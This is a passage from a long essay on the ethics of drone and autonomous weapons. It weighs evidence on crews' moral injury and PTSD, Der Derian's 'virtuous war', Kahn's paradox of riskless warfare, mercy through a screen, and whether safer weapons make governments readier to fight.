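In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues that people who work closely with a machine can become morally "enmeshed" with it and feel responsible for killings they did not choose. Alexander disputes the assumption, held by many supporters of autonomous weapons and some critics, that soldiers will feel little responsibility for what the machine does. Those critics fear that soldiers will become indifferent.

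The user could still feel guilty for launching the weapon. Alexander compares the user to a company commander whose Marines commit a crime. The commander did not fire and could not control each Marine once they had left, but he sent them and may feel responsible for the victims. The drone's user may bear even more of the guilt, because a drone cannot take the blame as a Marine who murders a prisoner can.

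People can also feel responsible for outcomes they could not control. Alexander imagines a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while its owner is inside. Like Williams's lorry driver, the owner will probably feel regret, even though software was driving. Alexander also cites a suggestion by Jai Galliott, one of Cappuccio's co-authors, that operators may suffer moral injury if a system prevents them from overseeing a killing in line with their own values. This could make a hurried human on the loop worse off than a pilot or someone who launches the drone and leaves, because the supervisor would watch the wrong person die knowing he had two seconds to stop it and was too slow.

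Crews could also suffer moral injury through betrayal, which Shay stressed in his account of the condition. The betrayal would come from the officers who vouch for the drone, since they have authority over the crew and it does not. If they say the software can distinguish a rifle from a crutch, and it then kills a man on crutches, the crew may feel that their commanders deceived them. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Potential of Moral Injury* (Alexander, 2024) lists several things that could deepen the injury, including software whose decision nobody can explain, and automation bias, which may have led the crew to ignore signs that the machine was wrong.

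*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments that resemble the last case. Participants in a simulated drone war decided whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians, received feedback from an AI, and could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire. They did not know that the feedback was random. Someone in a real war who gives up a correct answer and kills a civilian could feel both guilty for trusting the machine over his own eyes and betrayed by the commanders who gave it to him.

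Soldiers may also grow attached to machines. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and genders and sometimes held funerals for destroyed ones. Some teams asked technicians to repair a damaged robot without replacing its parts, so that it would remain the same robot. On rare occasions soldiers put themselves in danger to protect one. Soldiers attached in this way might grieve when a robot is lost, and might also feel ashamed if their robot killed a child, as they would if a teammate had done it.

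This evidence supports Alexander only in part. He cites research by Victoria Groom and colleagues that found people may feel a robot is part of themselves while they control it remotely, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. If so, autonomy could weaken an operator's sense that "I did this", even if some feeling of responsibility remains. Operators are also unlikely to become attached to a drone that destroys itself on its first flight.

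Alexander calls his argument a theoretical exploration. He gives good reasons to expect some injuries among people who launch autonomous weapons, but he doesn't show that they would suffer as many as drone crews do. An officer who draws a search area on a map and sees no video may suffer much less than a sensor operator who has watched a family for weeks. The officer's feelings could also change years later if he learns more about what happened or comes to think about it differently.

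### No study has measured the effect

There appears to be no published study of psychological outcomes among people who use autonomous weapons. In his 2024 dissertation, Alexander reported finding no comprehensive study of the subject, and in an article a year later he wrote that the only relevant data came from drone crews. The study that Congress ordered also concerns drone crews, so it won't show how autonomous weapons affect the people who use them.

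Researchers could start with people who already supervise automatic weapons, such as Patriot and Phalanx crews. Most of their targets are missiles, but the Patriot crews who shot down allied jets in 2003 know what it is like when an automatic system kills the wrong people. Researchers could also run a simulation in which some participants approve every attack, some supervise and some only choose the search area, then compare how guilty each group feels after the simulated weapon kills a civilian. The simulation would be cheap, but brief guilt in a laboratory is a poor predictor of long-term illness after a war.

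They would also have to decide what to measure. Veterans Affairs Canada's *An expert-driven consensus framework for the study of potentially morally injurious events* (2026) reports that there is still no clear agreement on what moral injury is or which events may cause it.

### How many cases could autonomy prevent?

There is no direct evidence, so an estimate has to start from drone crews. Chappelle and colleagues found in 2014 that 4.3% of crew members had the symptoms of PTSD, or 43 in every 1,000. Nobody knows how many of these cases stem from the decision to kill. The table shows what would follow if a quarter, half or all of them did.

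| Share of the 43 cases caused by deciding to kill | Prevented if software decides | Prevented if people still review the footage | Change from 43 if strikes also double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 11 | 5 | 32 more |
| Half | 22 | 11 | 22 more |
| All | 43 | 22 | None |

The second column shows the scenario most favourable to autonomy, assuming that everyone whose illness came from deciding to kill stays well once software decides, while all other cases remain.

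The third column shows the result if people still review footage of the strikes and half of those who would have become ill from making the decision become ill anyway, from what they see or from guilt about launching the weapon. The true proportion is unknown.

The last column assumes that strikes double, the same 1,000 people review all of them, and the remaining cases rise in proportion. In the middle row, autonomy with review prevents 11 of the original 43 cases and leaves 32. Doubling the strikes raises the remaining cases to about 65, which is 22 more than the original number. Even a one-third increase in strikes would cancel the benefit. Assuming that cases double is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because some of them may come from night shifts and long weeks, which need not double with strikes.

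Autonomy might also reduce the number of people who do this work. If an air force needed 400 people instead of 1,000 and their rate of illness stayed the same, it would have 17 cases, 26 fewer than before. That is a larger reduction than removing the decision produces in either of the first two rows. Riesen relies on this effect when he writes that fewer pilots and soldiers mean less psychological harm. But the 400 might each have to watch two and a half times as many strikes, and the 600 who left might go to more dangerous jobs. An air force could also reduce its crews by automating flight and still have a person approve each target.

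PTSD is only part of the harm. *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* (Woolley, 2025), a thesis by a Royal Air Force wing commander, cites a survey of American drone crews in which 10.7% reported high emotional distress but only 1.6% reported high levels of PTSD symptoms. Woolley suggests that moral injury could explain the difference. This is speculative, because the survey didn't ask about guilt, shame or killing. If she is right, autonomy could help many more people than the table suggests, but Alexander's objections would also matter more, since they concern moral injury.

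Colon Rivera and colleagues found a link between events involving non-combatants and moral injury. A weapon that killed fewer civilians might therefore protect its users even if they watched every strike, while one that killed more could leave them worse off than the drone crews they replaced.

### Could an army protect crews in other ways?

If watching does much of the harm, an army could automate some of the watching and leave the decision to a person. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, said in the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* that seeing the aftermath of a missile strike was hard, but that "what the people were doing to each other" stayed with him most. Software could search hours of video for a particular vehicle, or assess the damage to a building, so fewer people would have to see such things. The person who approves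 a strike must still look closely enough to judge it, so this would not remove all the harm.

Yackley also described "seat locks", which kept experienced operators at their controls after a shift of eight to 12 hours until someone told them they could leave. An air force that trains enough operators can end this practice without changing who chooses the target.

Support after a strike is another option. The RAF requires its Reaper crews to go through Trauma Risk Management, a structured conversation led by colleagues, after every strike on a human target. Woolley reports that crews like it but that evidence it reduces lasting symptoms is limited. She also cites an open trial of a therapy for combat trauma, including moral injury, in which 44 US Marines improved. The trial had no comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway.

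The evidence for these measures is also weak, but an air force can try them now and stop if they fail. They also leave a person able to refuse a strike. Riesen's premise that no other feasible measure would work as well is therefore unproven. The psychological case for autonomy would be stronger if an air force had already fixed its shifts, staffing and treatment and many of its crews were still falling ill from deciding to kill.

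### Is guilt only a harm?

Guilt may prevent wrongful killing, but the estimate counts it only as a harm to be prevented. A pilot who expects to feel terrible about killing a child has a personal reason to look again before firing. Woolley argues that some moral injury may show that an armed force has recruited people with ordinary moral standards, who are more likely to question orders. Its absence would worry her more, because a force that felt nothing might become inhumane. Troubled veterans can also tell the public what happened, as Brandon Bryant did.

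Riesen sees guilt and blame mainly as burdens that a state should lift from young soldiers. He concedes that sharing responsibility might make a drone pilot more careless, but says it cannot have this effect on an autonomous weapon, which behaves the same way whoever is to blame. This is true of the software, but people still decide when to launch the weapon and how certain it must be before attacking, and they may take more risks if they expect to feel nothing afterwards. *Crimes of Dispassion* compares autonomous weapons with historical episodes of systematic violence in which people killed dispassionately and responsibility was diffuse.

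The two views conflict less if one distinguishes between expecting to feel guilty and being ill for years. Expecting guilt can restrain a pilot before a strike, but nightmares 20 years later protect nobody, and they may come from a lawful strike that saved a patrol. Woolley agrees that the RAF has a duty to protect its crews and thinks it does too little. An army should therefore want people who are capable of guilt, and should treat those who become ill from it.

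Guilt is also an unreliable restraint. Anger or a wish for revenge can overwhelm it, and guilt may make a decent soldier hesitate when a gunman is about to shoot someone. The claim that morally injured forces behave better is unproven. Still, an army that removes guilt from the decision to fire should replace it with other safeguards, such as independent testing of the weapon and a named officer who must answer for each launch.

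### People who live under drones

Riesen's principle concerns a state's own soldiers, but drones also frighten the people below them. The best-known account, *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, draws on more than 130 interviews about the American campaign in north-west Pakistan. People said they were constantly afraid because they could hear the drones but did not know when one would strike. Some avoided gatherings and funerals or kept children home from school.

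These interviews are good evidence of what some people went through, but they cannot show how common it was. The researchers did not interview a random sample, and organisations that opposed the strikes helped them find many of the witnesses. The interviewees also lived among militants and through Pakistani military operations, which may have caused some of their distress.

People in Pakistan feared drones that human crews controlled, so fear of drones does not depend on autonomy. Taking the crew out of the decision could reduce that fear if the weapons attacked less often and made fewer mistakes. It could also make the fear worse, because people under a piloted drone can at least hope that a person will notice a child or a white flag, but under an autonomous one they may not know whether the software will mistake a shovel for a rifle. An army that no longer needed a crew for each drone could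 also keep far more of them overhead.

Even a small effect on civilians could outweigh the benefit to crews. In a town of 20,000 people, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share with PTSD would mean 40 more cases. Among 1,000 crew members, autonomy could prevent 43 cases if all of them came from deciding to kill. If the share in the town fell by 0.2 points instead, the total number of cases prevented would nearly double. Any count of the psychological harm has to include civilians, but there seems to be no study comparing those under autonomous drones with those under piloted ones.

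### Soldiers' morale

Soldiers at the front also live under drones. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* reports that they call the constant observation "a thousand snipers in the sky". The article distinguishes combat morale, the willingness to fight under extreme conditions, from service morale, a soldier's long-term commitment to daily duties. It also considers a society's willingness to support its armed forces. It relies on historical cases and reports from Ukraine and does not measure morale.

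New weapons can raise morale on one side and lower it on the other. When tanks first went into battle in 1916, they made Canadian infantry feel secure and panicked the Germans. A robot that enters a building first might similarly encourage the soldiers behind it. They would be less encouraged if they thought it might mistake them for the enemy, so an army would need to show them that it could tell the difference.

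Morale could suffer among the people who supervise the machines. British Reaper crews felt that the public and other aircrew undervalued them, according to Woolley, and until 2019 they could not receive campaign medals for missions they flew from home. A supervisor who no longer flies the aircraft or chooses the target may find it even harder to see the job as soldiering. Better recognition and a proper career might help morale, but neither would make it easier to stay alert through a night shift in which the machine makes every decision.

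## Is a war fought without risk to one's own side clean or virtuous?

An officer who launches autonomous drones from another continent neither faces danger nor chooses whom to kill. Supporters might call a war fought this way clean, and a government might present it as virtuous. The international relations scholar James Der Derian distrusted both words long before drones could select targets. In *Virtuous war/virtual theory*, he coined "virtuous war" for a way of fighting that combines the technical ability to use force from a distance, "with no or minimal casualties", and a belief that morality requires doing so (Der Derian, 2000).

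### What Der Derian saw in the 1990s

His research began on a hill in the Mojave Desert, where he watched the US Army's first digitised war game. Every soldier and weapon carried laser sensors, cameras filmed from the hilltops, and computer networks controlled the mock battle. He thought the exercise had all the equipment of war but not its life-or-death stakes.

The real wars of the 1990s began to look similar, at least to Americans. Der Derian lists 270 American deaths in the Gulf War of 1991 (more than half of them accidental), 18 in the Mogadishu raid of 1993, and no NATO combat deaths in the Kosovo air campaign of 1999. He doubts that most people could give acceptable figures for enemy deaths, because the United States stopped publishing those counts after Vietnam. Most estimates of Iraqi military deaths in the Gulf War are in the tens of thousands.

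Kaempf argues in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that the United States deliberately chose to fight with little risk to its own soldiers. After Vietnam it ended conscription, bought more precise weapons and adopted the Weinberger Doctrine, which Kaempf interprets as making public support depend on low American casualties. In the 1991 Gulf War, keeping those casualties down was a central aim from the start.

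Television mattered because it connected the fighting to public opinion. Der Derian writes that pictures of a starving child helped draw American troops into Somalia, and that pictures of a dead American soldier dragged through the streets hastened their departure. Eighteen deaths were few by the standards of earlier wars but enough to change American policy. Der Derian later called the alliance of armed forces, arms makers, and news and film companies the "military-industrial-media-entertainment network", a phrase he was still using in a talk in New York (Der Derian, 2009, *Virtuous War*).

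Der Derian also worried that people who train on screens and then fight through them may learn how to kill without learning to take responsibility for it. TRANSCEND's *Book Review of ‘Virtuous War’* retells his story of the American general who ran computer simulations of a desert war before fighting one in 1991. He asked whether a more realistic war game makes it easier to confuse the game with the war.

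The worry that remote warfare makes killing feel like a game is poorly supported for drone crews. Some crew members have developed nightmares and lasting guilt from what they saw on screen, so it evidently did not feel like a game to them. The worry is more convincing for the public, who see a few seconds of edited footage, and for an officer who marks a search area on a map and receives no video.

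### A critical term, and how others use it

Der Derian chose the phrase "virtuous war" because he considers it an oxymoron. He says that such war, whatever its promoters would like to believe, is "still about killing". In the updated edition of his book *Virtuous War*, he argues that a misguided faith in such wars contributed to a flawed response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the disastrous invasion of Iraq.

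Der Derian calls NATO's Kosovo campaign a "virtuous war" because NATO's leaders presented it as a humanitarian duty and lost nobody in combat. The term has nothing to do with virtue ethics or a soldier's character, so a drone pilot in a virtuous war may or may not show mercy. It also doesn't mean that the war is just. Whether NATO's leaders were right to bomb depends on what Serbian forces were doing to Kosovo's Albanians and what else might have stopped them.

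Some writers use the term "virtuous war" without Der Derian's irony. In a master's thesis, *Forging new just war principles for the virtuous war era*, Torál (2023) treats virtuous war as a new period in the history of warfare and proposes extra moral principles and a model United Nations resolution to govern it. These proposals may be useful, but they assume that virtuous wars are a distinct kind of war. Der Derian gave no threshold of casualties or distance separating virtuous wars from others, and the reviewer in *Virtuous War* (E-International Relations) found little theory in his book beyond its main thesis. The term is more useful as a warning about how governments describe their wars than as a category of war.

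Boulianne Gobeil (2015), in *New technology, same old strategy*, extends the idea to AI. He argues that armed drones already separate the two sides to an extreme degree, and that the American search for cleaner and more distant violence leads logically to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli make a related argument about "surrogate warfare", in which a state shifts the burden of fighting to others, such as local militias and machines.

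Boulianne Gobeil is probably right that the motive that led from the bomber to the drone also leads to the autonomous weapon. But he extrapolates from American wars of choice, and later autonomous weapons do not fit that pattern well. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial computer, nothing like a superintelligence. Russia was losing huge numbers of soldiers at the time and did not send the drone on a humanitarian mission. An army can take humans out of the loop because its radio links fail or its pilots are dying, even if it has no interest in fighting a clean war.

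### Three meanings of "clean"

People who call a war clean may mean that few of their own soldiers die, that few civilians die, or that those who do the killing carry no moral burden. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would test it | Kosovo, 1999 | American Reaper strikes | Drone war in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few deaths on one's own side | A count that continues after the opening campaign | True for NATO in combat | True for the crews | False for both armies |
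| Few civilian deaths | Independent counts, compared with other ways of doing the same mission | About 500 deaths | Varied greatly from year to year in Pakistan | Drones regularly kill civilians |
| No moral burden on those who kill | Long-term studies, and a judgement of what each person did | Little evidence | False for some crew members | Almost no research |

The first claim is the easiest to check, but the answer depends on the period counted. Kaempf reports that 40 American soldiers died in Afghanistan between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, by which time the Taliban government had fallen. By August 2012 the total was 1,961. In Iraq, 139 died before President Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003, and 4,422 had died by August 2012. The opening campaigns account for about 2% and 3% of these deaths, so anyone who had called the wars nearly free of American casualties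 after the first few months would have been badly wrong. Kaempf regards even the later totals as low for wars of that length, which is fair by historical standards.

Autonomous weapons might repeat this pattern. They are best at destroying vehicles, radars and other objects that sensors can recognise, which is much of the work of defeating an army. Governing the country afterwards means searching houses and dealing with crowds, which are the tasks that software handles worst and that put soldiers in the most danger.

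Keeping soldiers safe also does not mean that civilians are safe. The missile strike on the Minab school killed more than a hundred children without requiring anyone in the launch crews to be in danger. An army may even protect its own soldiers by shifting risk onto civilians. A low number of civilian deaths could just mean that few people lived nearby.

The third claim is the hardest to test because it covers both distress and blame, and an army can reduce distress without reducing blame. If calling a war "clean" means only that nobody on the winning side feels distressed, that is a poor reason to admire it.

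All three claims leave out the deaths of enemy soldiers. Many of the Iraqis who died in 1991 had been conscripted by Saddam Hussein's government. A campaign that killed 20,000 such conscripts, no civilians and none of its own soldiers would pass the first two tests. It would be strange to call that campaign "clean", though it might be justified.

### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

Some philosophers go further and doubt that an army in no danger may kill enemy soldiers at all. The American legal scholar Paul Kahn made this argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), soon after Kosovo. It starts from a puzzle about ordinary war. Soldiers kill people who have done them no personal wrong and who may have had no choice about fighting, yet most people do not call this murder. Kahn's explanation is that each soldier threatens the other:

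1. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because each side puts the other at risk, so each acts in self-defence.
2. An army that fights without risk faces no threat from the soldiers it kills.
3. Therefore its soldiers cannot claim self-defence, and they lose their licence to kill.

Every sensible commander tries to protect his own troops while endangering the enemy's. Paradoxically, if Paul Kahn is right, an army that succeeds completely in this loses the right to keep fighting the same way.

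Paul Kahn concludes that riskless war must become policing. A police officer may not shoot a man for wearing the wrong uniform. The officer needs evidence about what that man has done or is about to do, and should arrest him if possible. Kahn also thinks that policing needs different institutions to control the decision to use force. The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson (2015) applies the same reasoning to soldiers with enhanced bodies. He imagines a "Superpower" whose soldiers face no threat from an "Underdog", and argues that the usual justification for killing the Underdog's soldiers no longer applies.

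Kaempf agrees that mutual risk gives soldiers their licence to kill, in law as well as morality. The legal claim is doubtful. International humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants who are asleep, eating or far from the front, and no treaty requires the attacker to be in danger. Kaempf concedes that armies have always sought an advantage and that wars between exact equals are very rare, so he requires only "relative symmetry" across the war as a whole. But he doesn't say how much asymmetry is too much, so an army couldn't tell when it had lost its licence.

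### Is shared danger what permits killing?

The easiest reply is that soldiers may defend other people. Serbian forces in Kosovo could do little to a pilot at 15,000 feet, but they killed Albanian villagers. A police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker from a rooftop is safe, and nobody thinks that safety makes the shot wrong. The same applies to a Reaper crew protecting a patrol under fire. Premise 2 therefore gives no reason to withhold permission in most wars, because an enemy who cannot hurt the crew can usually hurt someone else.

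The reply fails only when the enemy can hurt nobody. Suppose air attacks have destroyed a garrison's vehicles, guns and radios, and its soldiers are hiding in a valley with no food. *Virtues and Rules in War*, by Rebera and Wood, discusses the related case of fleeing troops. They can't return fire at that moment, but they may regroup and attack again, so the law permits killing them, and Rebera and Wood think morality does too. This argument works for an army in retreat but is less persuasive for the garrison, particularly if a drone can watch the only road out.

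Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, rejects premise 1. He argues that people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not the danger is shared. Suppose a bank robber points a gun at a guard, and the guard draws his own. Each now threatens the other, so the theory of mutual risk would allow either to shoot in self-defence. But the robber clearly may not, because he created the danger and the guard did nothing wrong by responding.

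In war, this means that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause may be liable to attack even if their enemy is safe. A defender could use drones against an invading army and still be morally permitted to attack it. An invader could not justify killing the defenders by exposing his own troops to equal danger, any more than the robber could by taking off his bulletproof vest. McMahan's view therefore removes the paradox, and the justice of the war matters far more in his view than in Paul Kahn's.

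Basing liability to be killed on responsibility has a serious difficulty of its own, which the philosopher Seth Lazar sets out in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a review of McMahan's book *Killing in War*. The difficulty is deciding how much responsibility makes someone liable. If a little is enough, many civilians are liable too, including workers who make shells and perhaps voters who supported the invasion, which weakens the protection of civilians. If it takes a lot, many soldiers are not liable, such as a conscript who believes his government's lies and has never fired his rifle. Even a just war would then be very hard to fight, because no army can tell the guilty conscripts from the innocent ones.

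Michael Walzer's older view avoids the dilemma by using a less demanding test. As Lazar summarises it, people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. This still distinguishes soldiers from civilians and doesn't require the attacker to be in danger. But it also allows invading soldiers to kill the defenders, which McMahan finds unacceptable.

Paul Kahn's conclusion about policing is more convincing than his argument for it. Whatever makes a soldier liable to attack, he should be killed only when necessary. An infantryman who tries to capture an armed man may die, so shooting may be the only reasonable choice. A drone crew in no danger can often wait, warn the man or call for troops to arrest him. The crew's safety therefore removes some of the excuses for killing when there was an alternative, though it does not remove the permission to kill.

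Autonomy adds very little to the paradox, since a Reaper crew is already out of the enemy's reach. In Ukraine, where both armies hunt drone pilots, the mutual risk that Paul Kahn requires still exists. But autonomy does make his remedy of policing harder to apply, because policing requires evidence about an individual and an autonomous weapon usually attacks whatever matches a general profile. If an army that faces no risk ought to behave more like a police force, it has more reason to keep a human in the loop.

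### Does safe killing need courage?

Another complaint is that remote pilots have little use for the martial virtues of courage, loyalty, honour and mercy, as the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "War Without Virtue?" (2013). Courage means overcoming fear, and loyalty to comrades involves sharing danger with them, but a pilot thousands of kilometres from the enemy is in no danger. Sparrow senses something dishonourable in killing people who cannot shoot back, though he admits the feeling is hard to explain. He also doubts that a pilot can feel real compassion for a figure on a screen.

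Soldiers have to overcome other fears besides the fear of death. A pilot may be afraid of killing the wrong person, or of telling a colonel that a strike looks unlawful. Sparrow accepts that refusing the colonel takes moral courage but says that it isn't distinctively martial, since surgeons and rescue workers need it too. Rebera and Wood reply by citing the psychologist Norman Dixon, a Second World War veteran, who observed that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury. If so, military training has always been partly about moral courage.

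In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Oxford theologian Nigel Biggar thinks Sparrow expects too much uniformity. He points out that people have always waged war at different distances from danger, and that armies need physical courage mainly from front-line troops and those who may have to join them. Sparrow objects that moral courage does not distinguish a drone pilot from an armed police officer, and Biggar asks why it should.

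The complaint that remote pilots face no risk seems to be a reason not to give them medals for bravery under fire, but it's hard to see why a pilot's safety would make a strike wrong. If it would have been permissible to fire the same missile with the same care from a crewed jet, the people it kills are no worse off because the pilot was operating a drone from Nevada.

The feeling that safe killing is unfair is also a weaker objection than it looks. Biggar says that the aim of fighting is to apply the greatest force where the enemy is weakest, and Sparrow himself agrees that war is not a game and need not be fair. Church leaders felt the same distaste for new weapons in 1139, when the Second Lateran Council forbade the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers". Armies kept using crossbows, and later rifles and artillery, without giving up the idea of an honourable soldier.

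### Mercy through a screen

Mercy is a more important case because it decides whether somebody lives. Sparrow argues that a drone's cameras and screens can't convey enough of a person's humanity for the pilot to show genuine mercy. Biggar doubts this. He cites Dave Grossman, who wrote that soldiers are more reluctant to kill the closer they are to the enemy, and Paul Scharre, who noted that a drone's camera can give a pilot a close view of the target. Seeing an enemy on a screen may therefore be enough for a pilot to show him mercy, even if they never meet.

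Rebera and Wood describe a case from 2023 in which Ukrainian drones pursued Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, up and down his trench until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded with the pilots. They suspected a trick but hesitated. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade discussed it and ordered the pilots to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact with Anitin later said he had felt sorry for him, although Anitin was an enemy.

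One well-publicised rescue refutes the claim that a screen makes mercy impossible. It can't show how often drone pilots spare people, and Ukraine had good reason to publicise a surrender. It is much weaker evidence about courage, because Ukrainian pilots often work within range of the enemy and so face risk themselves. Rebera and Wood acknowledge that danger in their notes but still treat the pilots' conduct as evidence about technologies that radically reduce risk.

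Anitin's survival also depended on people at several points. The pilot had to understand an improvised plea and hold fire despite doubting it. Officers had to decide that one prisoner was worth the risk of a trap. Someone then had to lead a frightened man across a battlefield. Ukraine's ten drones in "Terminator mode" would presumably have attacked him as soon as he left the trench. His case is the best evidence that remote pilots can still be merciful, and it is also a reason to keep them, because with an autonomous weapon nobody would be there to feel sorry for the target.

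Designers could program a drone to recognise raised hands or a white flag, so that it would spare some people without feeling anything. That ability would be well worth having, but soldiers surrender in ways that nobody predicted, and enemies would soon learn to fake whichever signal the software recognised.

### Rules or character?

If remote crews are calm and have time to think, they may need strict rules more than good character. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2016 that rules are easier to apply consistently and make it easier to check what crews did. A pilot in an office can interpret a complicated rule correctly, which would be unfair to expect of an infantryman under fire. Neil Renic, who has written a history of the warrior ideal, finds that the ideal has already moved from accepting danger towards restraint and professional conduct.

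Rebera and Wood think this overstates the change. A rule against attacking civilians is easy to state, but someone still has to decide whether the man carrying a shovel is a civilian. Such cases are hard whether a person starts from a rule or from a virtue. They conclude that the only change lower risk makes is that crews have better conditions for moral judgement and deserve less forgiveness when they judge badly. They would train crews in practical wisdom (the ability to notice what matters in a situation and weigh it well) and in healthy scepticism about AI output.

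Biggar disagrees with Vallor's warning about moral deskilling, calling drone pilots "differently skilled, not de-skilled". He argues that they get no practice in physical courage, but that pain, fear and anger are less likely to distort their judgement, and that they gain experience with every decision.

Biggar does not extend this confidence to fully autonomous weapons. He thinks people should expect such a weapon to act imprudently, because it cannot depart from its instructions when circumstances change. He would allow one only against a very grave threat, after its users had honestly considered the worst that could happen and decided they could bear it. If they could not, he says, they should accept defeat.

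### Do governments start safe wars more readily?

Even if each strike is permissible, governments may go to war more often when their own side faces little risk. Prospect's *Virtual war* (2000), an essay on Kosovo, observed that NATO's citizens took part only as spectators of events as remote from their own interests as a football match. It asked what will restrain a democracy from starting a war that requires neither mobilisation nor sacrifice. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection *Ethics, Technology & War*, Walzer similarly thinks that low military and political risk tempts governments both to use drones more and to relax the rules for using them.

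In 2011, the Obama administration used the safety of American forces as one legal reason for not asking Congress to authorise the air campaign in Libya. American law requires a president to end military "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. American aircraft and drones were still firing missiles when that limit passed, but the administration argued that its part in the campaign did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces had suffered no casualties and faced no serious threat of any. Obama's lawyers also relied on the campaign's limited aims.

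Libya alone can't show that drones made the intervention more likely, because the United States might have bombed it with crewed aircraft anyway. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tried to isolate the effect of drones in survey experiments, which they reported in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). Americans read about a possible military operation and said whether they would support it. The researchers randomly varied details such as the operation's goal and whether it would use drones or ground troops, so differences in support must come from those details rather than from differences between the readers.

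Participants were more willing to support force when drones would do the fighting than when ground troops would. The purpose of the operation also mattered, and Walsh and Schulzke describe the effect of drones as important but nuanced. Their results support the first step of the argument, that safer weapons make force more popular, but do not show that governments act on this. Participants were also answering questions about an imaginary country, so they risked nothing by being wrong.

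The political effect of drones depends on how close the decision to fight was. If drones raised support for an operation from 20% to 30%, or from 70% to 80%, the government would probably make the same choice. The same ten-point rise could be decisive if it took support from 45% to 55%. Safer weapons should therefore make the most difference to wars the public is unsure about, which may include many of the least necessary ones.

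Public opinion restrains some governments much more than others. Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine despite enormous losses among its own soldiers. A ruler who can ignore that many deaths has less need of drones to make a war politically possible.

### What happens after somebody shoots down a drone

Drones may make a conflict less likely to escalate, even if they make it more likely to start. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had small teams of American military officers and other security professionals play through crises that differed only in whether an opponent shot down a crewed aircraft or a drone. He then compared how the teams reacted.

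In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, teams were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions. Losing a crew led to calls for a forceful response, but teams that lost only a drone retaliated less, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint". Comparing the two cases makes his design better than a single wargame, although there were few teams and all of them played Americans. Players also do not have to face a dead pilot's family, and an opponent might react differently.

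Something similar happened in a real crisis in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian sites, then called off the attack, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

A country that loses a drone may show restraint because no pilot died, but the people a drone attacks have no reason to care whether it has a pilot. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops.

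Drones may make governments intervene more often but make each intervention less likely to escalate, so the total number of wars could rise or fall. Suppose a government faces ten crises. With crewed aircraft it intervenes in two, and each intervention has a 30% chance of growing into a larger war, which gives 0.6 expected wars. If drones cut that chance to 10%, the government could intervene in five crises and the expected number would fall to 0.5. If it intervened in eight, the number would rise to 0.8. The break-even point is six interventions. Nobody has measured the real figures, and interventions that stay small also kill people.

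### How far do these results apply to autonomous weapons?

Walsh and Schulzke, and separately Lin-Greenberg, studied drones that people control. Replacing a remote crew in Nevada with autonomy saves almost none of the attacker's soldiers, so it should add little to public support for war. Most of the effect on support came from taking the pilot out of the aircraft. Autonomy could make a bigger difference where it replaces infantry, because voters expect ground wars to cause heavy casualties among their own soldiers.

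People may also trust an autonomous weapon less than one controlled by a person. A voter who likes drones because they protect pilots might be appalled by software that chooses whom to kill, and politicians would worry about being blamed for its mistakes. This could make governments more reluctant to use such weapons until people got used to them.

Lin-Greenberg's finding probably carries over to the loss of an autonomous drone, since it also has nobody on board. The response to a mistaken attack by the drone is harder to predict. The government that launched it could say that the software malfunctioned and that it never ordered the strike, which might give the victims' leaders a way to avoid retaliating. They might equally suspect a lie, or demand to know why anyone launched a weapon that nobody could stop. Neither set of experiments examined the dangers of mistakes made at machine speed.

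### The body armour reply

Defenders of drones reply that this objection would also apply to body armour, field hospitals and rescue helicopters. These reduce deaths and injuries on the side that has them, so they too must make governments a little readier to fight. Yet nobody concludes that soldiers should go without armour to keep politicians cautious. A state that kept its soldiers in danger for that reason would be using the threat to their lives to restrain itself.

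Critics can answer that the difference in degree matters. A government that sends thousands of soldiers abroad in armour still has to expect some of them to die, whereas a government using an air force that risks nobody does not. This difference is real, and it explains why people worry about drones and not about helmets. It still doesn't show that a particular soldier ought to face a danger the army could remove.

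The objection also assumes that fear of casualties mostly prevents bad wars. Rwanda is the standard counterexample. After losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu, the American government was very reluctant to intervene in Africa, and it did little the following year while militias killed around 800,000 people in Rwanda. A safer way to intervene might have saved some of them. But autonomous weapons would have been a poor choice, because the killers often used machetes and lived among their victims, so software would have struggled to tell the two groups apart.

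Legislators can restrain a government without endangering its soldiers. They could require a vote whenever the armed forces carry out more than a set number of strikes in another country, whether or not their troops are at risk. Under such a rule, the Obama administration could not have avoided a vote on Libya by pointing out that no Americans had died. The rule would work only where the legislature is independent and willing to enforce it, but the deterrent effect of soldiers' deaths depends on much the same conditions.

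## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill?

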